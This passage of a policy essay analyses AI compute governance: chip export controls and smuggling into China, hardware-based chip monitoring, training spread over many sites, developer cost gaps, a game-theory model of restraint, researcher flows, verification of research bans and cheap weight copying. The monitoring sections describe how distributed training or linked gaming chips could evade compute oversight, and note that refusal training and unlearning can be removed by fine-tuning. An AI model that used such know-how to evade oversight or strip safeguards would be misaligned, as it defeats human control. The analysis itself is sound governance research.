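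Beijing also held back the trade, restricting imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington allowed them again. A US official told Congress in July 2026 that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that a limited number had arrived. Each buyer's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Some of China's present shortage is therefore the result of Chinese policy. Keeping foreign chips out also gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, much as Napoleon's blockade did for French cotton spinners.

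For most of this period, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a third country. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a related gap involving purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Officials tried to close that gap with guidance in June 2026. A rule on renting took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

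The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 counts for a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, which makes it harder to evade than the American computer controls of the 1990s, which applied to each machine separately. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to say what the rule has achieved.

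### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. It combines two estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 chips that had reportedly gone missing from legal supply, according to indictments and press investigations, and scales that number up to account for undetected cases. The second uses reporting on the Chinese grey market and is based on how many dealers there were and how much each sold. The two results overlap, but the combined range is still 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected.

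Other evidence is consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that uses public records, says its findings on diverted chips almost certainly understate the volume.

Smuggling added substantially to China's AI compute but had little effect on the global balance. About 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies that China had around 2 million in total, or 9 per cent of the world's.

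These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for which the evidence is patchier. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Whatever they conclude, one company's legal rentals could involve tens of thousands of chips.

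Chinese factories add little computing power relative to the number of chips they make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's are so much faster that Huawei's output will have under 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will contain Chinese-made HBM. Around half will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the others will depend on smuggled HBM or on HBM stockpiled before the 2024 controls, which should run out this year.

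The largest Huawei-owned site in China that Epoch AI has described is small by American standards. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts this data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of New Carlisle. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026. Its software is also less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Others report more success. techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips.

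The controls seem to have deprived China of a lot of compute, at least until Beijing began limiting imports itself. China would probably have lagged in chipmaking anyway, as the Soviet Union did in computers, and its government was already aiming for self-sufficiency in the 2010s. But Chinese companies had money and clearly wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get legally, since they paid smugglers up to twice the normal price. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that buying 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that purchase would also have more than doubled China's stock.

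The controls on equipment and memory look stronger than those on finished chips. A smuggled chip is ready to use, but smuggled memory still needs a logic die, which Huawei has trouble making well. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the longer run, denying China chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain beyond the reach of American rules.

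### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI compute to uranium. Uranium is enriched to make reactor fuel or bomb material, and compute is used in training to produce a model. Both processes are expensive, require equipment that few can make, and can serve safe or dangerous ends. But they note that chips do the processing, so a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant.

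In this version of the argument, the supply bottleneck is tighter for AI than for nuclear technology. Only one company makes EUV machines, while each of the dual-use goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Nuclear accounting methods could also be applied to AI chips, with serial numbers, a registry of owners and inspections of data centres.

Nuclear inspectors care about breakout time, which is how quickly a country could make enough material for one bomb. A rough equivalent for AI is how quickly a given number of chips could supply the compute to train a dangerous model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 chip can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second and achieves 30 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 1,000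 H100s would take over ten years to reach the threshold and 100,000 would take about six weeks. A few missing crates of chips therefore matter much less than one large undeclared site, provided that dangerous models need that much compute.

The comparison between AI chips and uranium fails in some practical ways. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't find them with radiation detectors. Someone with a published bomb design still needs uranium to build the bomb, but anyone who downloads a model's published weights can use the model without training it.

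A more serious objection is that chips have countless ordinary uses. Sastry and colleagues reply that controls need only cover a tiny part of the chip industry. In 2022, high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could control them without touching phones, cars or home computers. But the controlled chips also have ordinary uses. The same chip can answer a student's question and train a frontier model, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the leading developers.

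Reactor fuel contains at most about 5 per cent uranium-235, far below weapons grade, and no quantity of it will explode like a bomb. An inspector can tell it from weapons-grade uranium by measuring the uranium-235 content. The H20 was an attempt to create a similar distinction for chips, with a grade weak enough to sell. But a developer who connects enough weak chips gets much of the effect of strong ones, at a higher cost, so an inspector has to look at what the owner is doing with the chips.

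### Monitoring chips and data centres

Some proposals for controlling the use of AI chips work through companies. Cloud providers would report customers who rent enough compute for a very large training run, and manufacturers would record every sale. Other proposals would build the control into the hardware. A chip might be designed so that it can't connect to more than a certain number of others, or so that several parties must approve its use in a large training run. Sastry and colleagues think some of these ideas still need fundamental research.

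Checking a chip's location looks easier. A server at a known place can send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to see whether they have reached unauthorised places, according to ABC News.

Barnett sketches a much stricter regime for governments that want to stop dangerous training altogether. Governments would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, ban training above a compute threshold and track new chips from the factory onwards. Most ordinary inference could continue. Monitors would have to tell training from inference without reading customers' data, perhaps from the pattern of traffic between chips, since training involves a constant exchange of updates. Telling them apart has become harder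 because developers increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at tasks, and producing those attempts is inference. Barnett suggests that if rival states didn't trust any such method, they could fall back on switching chips off and letting foreign inspectors check that they stayed off. This would also end the ordinary uses of those chips.

Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than finding those already sold, because there are only a few factories to watch. Every year without tracking adds millions of chips that someone would later have to find.

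### Training spread over many sites

This depends on large training runs needing large data centres, a requirement developers have been working to loosen. In an ordinary run, each group of chips processes some of the data, calculates how the weights should change, and shares its result with the others after every step. This sharing requires very fast connections, so developers put the chips close together.

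Distributed training requires sites to exchange far less data, so an internet connection can be enough. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps several hundred steps, then sends the others a summary of how its weights have changed. The sites average their changes and continue from there. The trained model may be somewhat worse for the same amount of compute.

Public training runs on widely separated machines have been small. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. In 2026 the Templar project completed Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and is among the largest so far. It took around 5 × 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of Sastry and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Large companies also train across several buildings and campuses, and datacenterrichness's *Data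 Centers 2026* calls this a growing focus for the industry. Those campuses are enormous and have fast private connections, so spreading training across them does little to hide it.

If distributed training worked at the frontier, someone could divide 100,000 chips among more than a hundred sites. Each site would need roughly a megawatt and could look like any other commercial building, so the kind of satellite images that reveal New Carlisle would be of little use. Barnett discusses several responses, such as limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would bring a larger number of ordinary businesses under inspection. But somebody would still have to acquire all 100,000 chips, and spreading them out doesn't remove them from the manufacturer's sales records. Distributed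 training makes it more important to track chips from the factory, because looking for them afterwards is less useful.

### Earlier bottlenecks, and how long this one might last

Steam power once had a bottleneck that resembles ASML's. James Watt's improved engine needed a cylinder bored so accurately that the piston fitted closely along its whole length. The ironmaster John Wilkinson had a machine that could do this, and for about twenty years he supplied nearly all the cylinders for Watt's firm. Watt also held a patent until 1800. Even so, only about a quarter of the steam engines built in eighteenth-century Britain were Watt's. Mine owners with cheap coal were often content with the older Newcomen engine, even though it wasted fuel. Electricity had no similar bottleneck, because engineering firms in several countries were building good generators by the 1880s.

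The closest precedent is powerful computers in the 1990s, when buyers got around the bottleneck by linking ordinary machines. The equivalent today would be to train models on large numbers of gaming chips, millions of which are already in private hands. Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to this, only a loss of performance. Linking weaker chips built for AI is a less effective way around the bottleneck than linking ordinary computers was, because the weaker AI chips are scarce too. Huawei has plenty of ideas for connecting its chips but not enough memory to put in them.

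The manufacturing bottleneck will probably last into the 2030s. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made machines for advanced lithography until after 2030, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be far behind Nvidia's output that year, but not very far below the 23 million that Nvidia is making in 2026.

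Whether this counts as lasting containment depends on the goal. The supply chain could help keep China's compute well below America's for a decade or longer. But if the goal is to keep a determined state from gaining a capability that needs a fixed amount of compute, the supply chain delays that state by perhaps four or five years, and by less if developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer chips.

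## Training costs, few frontier developers and a worldwide supply of researchers

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that only a handful of companies can now raise the money for them. This seems to make AI easier to restrain, because a regulator has few companies to watch and an agreement would need few signatures. Knowledge of how to train such models is harder to restrict, because thousands of people in many countries have it and take it with them when they change employers.

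### What a frontier model costs

People who quote the cost of a model usually mean the final training run, which produces the weights. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate it with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed (their utilisation) in most training, and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3. At 30 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations (the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order) takes about 94 million H100-hours and costs roughly $190 million.

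*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimates of how fast the cost of training these models was rising. The estimates use amortised cost, which charges a training run only for the share of the chips' working life that it uses. By that measure, the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and on that trend the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027. For models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the full development cost, research staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy only 2 to 6 per cent, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study.

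The most expensive known training run to date cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Poleg's *Old/New* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the record has roughly doubled each year since, a little slower than the earlier trend. But the chart covers only models with a cost estimate, and developers have become secretive about their largest runs.

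Total spending has grown much faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You). OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Serving customers accounts for some of this, but not most of it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers.

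Research and development (R&D) costs so much because, before the final training run, developers test ideas at several scales, generate training data, and train models that they never release. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only around $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models.

A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The up-front cost is about what the entire Manhattan Project cost in today's money, whereas two merchants could finance Samuel Slater's spinning mill. AI developers rent much of their capacity, which spreads the expense over years but commits them to paying it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to about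 $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

Investors have so far been willing to pay. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company as a test case and concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. High costs have therefore kept out most would-be competitors but have not slowed the companies that remain. They would also do little to stop a large state, since the Soviet Union paid for its own atomic bomb despite being much poorer than the United States.

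### The spending gap and the cost of following

Companies behind the frontier have far smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Both start-ups listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2025 |
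|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Counted under staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Anthropic's compute spending is about eleven times that of the two Chinese companies combined, once their figures are scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its own projections, so they are less certain than those from the Chinese prospectuses. The ratio also doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, because larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can spend far more than either start-up.

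A leading developer spends most of its money finding out what works. A company that only wanted to follow, and could learn all of this for free, could have gone straight to the final training run and spent about a tenth of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

Real followers don't seem to save that much on experiments. If they could skip them, final training runs should take up most of their R&D compute budget. Denain and Wu put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Zhipu, against 9.6 per cent for OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but it falls to about 12 per cent without the company's video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter, but these two followers were still paying for a lot of experiments, though on budgets a small fraction the size of OpenAI's.

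Epoch AI doubts that a developer with a tenth of the compute can compete at the frontier. Training on a stronger model's outputs probably narrows the gap without closing it. The followers also have less revenue, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But a company can have a good business a year behind the frontier, and a model that far behind may still be dangerous if misused. Being first now costs tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax have kept competing on hundreds of millions.

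### How many developers are at the frontier

Five developers led in compute at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI is fairly sure Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

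The number of frontier developers is different when measured by capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. On the strictest definition, only these two developers are at the frontier, and one of them was well behind in compute a year earlier.

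Probably about five developers are within six months of the frontier, if all the companies with the most compute have used it to build competitive models. The best Chinese models have usually trailed the frontier by more than a few months but less than a year. Extending the limit to twelve months therefore adds several Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and brings the total to perhaps ten. These figures are rough because a company that does well on mathematics benchmarks may be much further behind on long software tasks, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how good their unreleased models are.

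The number of governments with authority over these developers may matter more for restraint. American companies own all five compute leaders, and most of the other developers within a year of them are Chinese. Together, the US and Chinese governments could give orders to nearly every developer on the list.

### A game between two developers

Two or five companies should find it easier to reach an agreement than fifty would. Their executives can meet in one room, and each company can track the others fairly closely. But each would still gain by breaking the agreement, and a simple game shows why this is true even with few players.

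Two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and continuing to build stronger models. Suppose each developer that continues creates risks that lower both developers' scores by 2 points. If only one continues, it also gains 3 points for taking the lead, and the other loses 3 more for falling behind. If both continue, neither gets ahead. The table lists A's result first.

| | B restrains itself | B continues |
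|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| A continues | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. A gets 1 point instead of 0 if B restrains itself, and −4 instead of −5 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and end up with −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

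More generally, a developer gains by continuing whenever the competitive advantage is worth more to it than the harm it does to itself, even if the harm to everyone else is enormous. Adding more developers doesn't change this comparison, so a company with one rival has the same reason to defect as a company with twenty. But when there are few developers, the others are more likely to notice a breach and can more easily agree on how to respond.

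Suppose a developer that breaks the agreement is caught with probability *q* and then incurs a penalty *p*. Developers will keep the agreement if *q* × *p* is larger than *g* − *h*, which is 1 in this example. A penalty of 4 points is enough if half of all breaches are detected, but not if only a fifth are.

Repeated dealings can deter defection as a penalty would. If each developer restrains itself until the other defects, then abandons restraint for good, a defector gains 1 point once and loses 4 in every later round, so a one-in-five chance of another round after each one is enough to deter it. This assumes that the rival notices the defection at once and that a lead can't be decisive. A developer that expects one secret round to put it permanently ahead has little reason to care about later rounds.

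Restraint is easier if the companies fear falling behind more than they value being ahead. Suppose a lead is worth only 1 point, while falling behind still costs 3. Each company then prefers to hold back if its rival holds back (0 instead of −1), and to continue if its rival continues (−4 instead of −5). Either outcome is stable once both expect it. In this version, known as an assurance game, neither company wants to cheat, and each mainly needs good evidence that the other isn't cheating.

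In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. This position fits an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, since calling for everyone to slow down commits it to nothing until the others accept. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. Anthropic has some $895 billion of commitments to pay for, so falling behind would be very expensive. OpenAI is under similar pressure, having committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

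A government can impose the penalty on developers within its reach. The United States could inspect all five compute leaders and fine any that broke a rule, which would solve the game among them. Nobody has comparable authority over the United States and China. Each would have to detect the other's breaches and then punish them itself, through trade restrictions or by resuming its own programme. The Baruch Plan failed over the same difficulty.

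Having few developers makes restraint within one country much easier, but it helps with restraint between countries only if they can check on each other. A country whose developers are several months ahead can still pause without losing its lead, as long as the pause is shorter than the lead.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The supply of researchers is much less concentrated than the supply of chips. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. In 2022, 47 per cent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, and 18 per cent had earned theirs in the United States. American institutions employed 42 per cent, down from 59 per cent, and Chinese ones employed 28 per cent, up from 11 per cent.

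Many of the Chinese researchers in America have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were originally from China and worked at American institutions, 87 still did in 2025. Money is probably part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

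But China no longer depends on researchers returning from abroad. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation. An American version of Britain's ban on artisans emigrating would not have affected the majority, who had never studied or worked in the United States.

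Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who can train a frontier model, because the leading developers publish less than they used to and a person can write an excellent paper without ever having managed a run on 100,000 chips. MacroPolo's figures measure the pool from which developers recruit, which is worldwide. They are less useful for showing who has experience of building the largest models, which is mostly concentrated in a few American companies.

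### How know-how moves between developers

AI methods once spread mainly through publication. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a paper that anyone could read. Leading companies now guard their methods more carefully. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that competitors could use this information.

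Secrecy works less well when staff leave. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI, and they still know which experiments failed. But Epoch AI points out that people also move the other way, especially from universities to companies with more chips, so hiring brings ideas to the leading developers too.

Competitors can also reconstruct a method from very little information. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, won a major prediction contest in late 2020. Academic researchers knew some general features of its design, but not the detailed architecture or training methods. About seven months later, they published their own system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day that DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. They had trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, using perhaps half of AlphaFold 2's compute.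 On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on the contest's proteins, compared with about 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

A faster example comes from language models. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which had learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers released reasoning models within months. DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with around 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative guess for o1. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Catching up may have taken longer than it appears, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it.

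In both cases, the competitors learned from the announcement alone that the approach worked, so they could put their effort into one direction instead of many. A developer can keep its code secret, but it can hardly sell a product without revealing what the product can do.

Reconstruction still takes time and chips. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving during those months. Epoch AI cites a study of ordinary companies in which a 10 per cent increase in R&D by others working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 per cent. Market value isn't a measure of research progress, but the finding is no reason to think that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

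### How many people can advance the frontier

A worldwide pool of researchers would matter less if only a few of them could advance frontier AI. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the relevant population is in the thousands or tens of thousands. The estimate depends heavily on who is included. Frontier companies have thousands of technical staff, but counting all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies would bring the total to tens of millions.

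Even the narrow group is growing quickly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post, estimates that the number of employees is growing each year by a factor of 2 at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind. Each year more people have seen from the inside how a frontier developer works, though not all of the new employees are researchers.

Unlike Slater in Rhode Island, an AI researcher who leaves may not be able to obtain the necessary machines. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of progress in AI methods as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by R&D compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a developer with a tenth of a rival's R&D compute would need between six and seven times as much equally good research labour to keep up. The exponents are assumptions, but they fit the observation that several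 of the most important recent advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute.

Many individual advances, however, take little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 advances in training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute went into developing each. About half needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and about half took less than roughly 10²¹ operations in total. That many operations would cost around $2,000 by the formula above, or somewhat more because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. University groups and some individuals could afford that. But for the advances that did require significant resources, the amount needed has roughly doubled each year.

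Researchers can have good ideas on small machines, but they often need large ones to find out which ideas are worth using. Scher notes that many methods that do well in small experiments fall short in large ones, and that some of the most consequential advances help much more at large scale than at small scale. Chip controls therefore give a government some influence over research, mostly over large-scale testing, but they can do little to stop the flow of new ideas from small groups.

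### Checking limits on research

Some researchers who want to halt the most dangerous AI development would restrict research directly, because better methods would make any limit on compute less effective. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt, lists 28 measures that could help governments check whether others are complying.

The list's measures against secret projects rely mainly on people. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does. It offers them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they may interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty also lets members request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which that country cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested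 one. Scher also includes lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

Known developers would be easier to check. Inspectors could work on site permanently, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could be required to regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way, so a company planning to cheat would need all of them to lie. An AI system could read the developer's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher warns that the developer might trick such a system or fail to show it everything.

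Verification between rivals is seriously complicated by secrets, because evidence that a company is obeying a limit may also reveal methods its competitors want, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate. METR's staff could at least see the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes going further, with evaluators from several outside organisations working inside the company and regular reporting of figures, including how it divides its compute. American companies might accept this from American evaluators. It is hard to imagine them giving Chinese inspectors the same access, or DeepSeek giving it to Americans.

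Small experiments would largely escape detection. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and an experiment on that scale leaves few traces beyond the researcher's notes. A legal ban would still deter most people, because companies would stop funding the work and few researchers want to risk prison. Scher guesses informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, though this depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

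In the game above, the chance of detection is fairly high for a large company that has declared its work and low for a small group that hides it. The small group can also do much less damage to the agreement, unless it finds a method that needs few chips. The worst case is a secret state project, which could have many chips, capable researchers and an intelligence service to protect it. Monitoring researchers would also reveal less if AI systems did much of the research.

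Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate tracking key researchers as technically ready today. They give only a medium rating to monitoring research activity and to defining which research to ban. These ratings don't account for politics or law. Britain's ban on artisans emigrating needed no advanced technology, yet Parliament repealed it. In the United States, a ban on publishing AI methods would also have to survive the free-speech argument that won Daniel Bernstein a 1996 ruling on encryption code.

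## The near-zero cost of copying model weights

Governments can slow the creation of a new model by restricting the supply of chips, but this gives them less influence once the model exists. A second steam engine needed about as much iron and skilled labour as the first, and doubling a country's electricity supply required roughly twice as many power stations. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, takes a few hours and costs almost nothing. The copy works exactly as well as the original, which stays in place, and whoever receives the copy can make more. Encryption software such as PGP spread in the same way in the 1990s, but it cost far less to develop than an advanced AI model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

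### Copying time and training cost

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, which a line carrying 1 gigabit per second can transfer in about two and a quarter hours. The files for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and would take about three and a half hours on the same line.

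Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from January 2026. At $2 per chip-hour and 30 per cent utilisation, the final training run cost about $11 million, excluding earlier experiments. A hard drive big enough for the weights costs roughly $100, so that run cost roughly a hundred thousand times as much as copying the model. For the most expensive training runs, the ratio is above a million. For a spinning jenny it was close to one, since a mechanic who copied a jenny needed about the same wood and labour as the original builder.

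A developer can't recall the copies of a model it has published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open release as one-directional, because a company can publish a private model later but can't make a published model private again. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Zhipu, which publishes some of the leading open-weight models. A carmaker that discovers a fault can write to the registered owners, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a published model can only offer a safer version, and the people who want the dangerous one will keep it.

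Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but these safeguards offer limited protection because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up better, though a user can still give the model the missing information.

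### The hardware that a copy needs

The hardware needed to run a copied model is the main limit on its use, but it is a weak limit. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it.

Memory is usually the first obstacle. The chips need quick access to all the weights, because the model may use any of them to produce the next piece of text. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical description of its model, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). How much memory they fill depends on their precision, the number of bits the developer uses to store each one.

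| Precision | Memory for 2.8 trillion weights | H100 chips needed to hold them, at 80 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 35 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format. The files take up 1.56 terabytes rather than 1.4, partly because the format adds a scaling number for each small group of weights. Holding them in memory takes 20 H100s. Manufacturers usually put eight in a server, so that means three servers with 24 chips. NVIDIA tested the model on eight of its newer GB300 chips, which together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. That leaves some room for the text the model is working on.

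At $2 an hour each, 24 H100s rent for about $48 an hour. That would deter a curious teenager, but a small company or a criminal gang could afford it. Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

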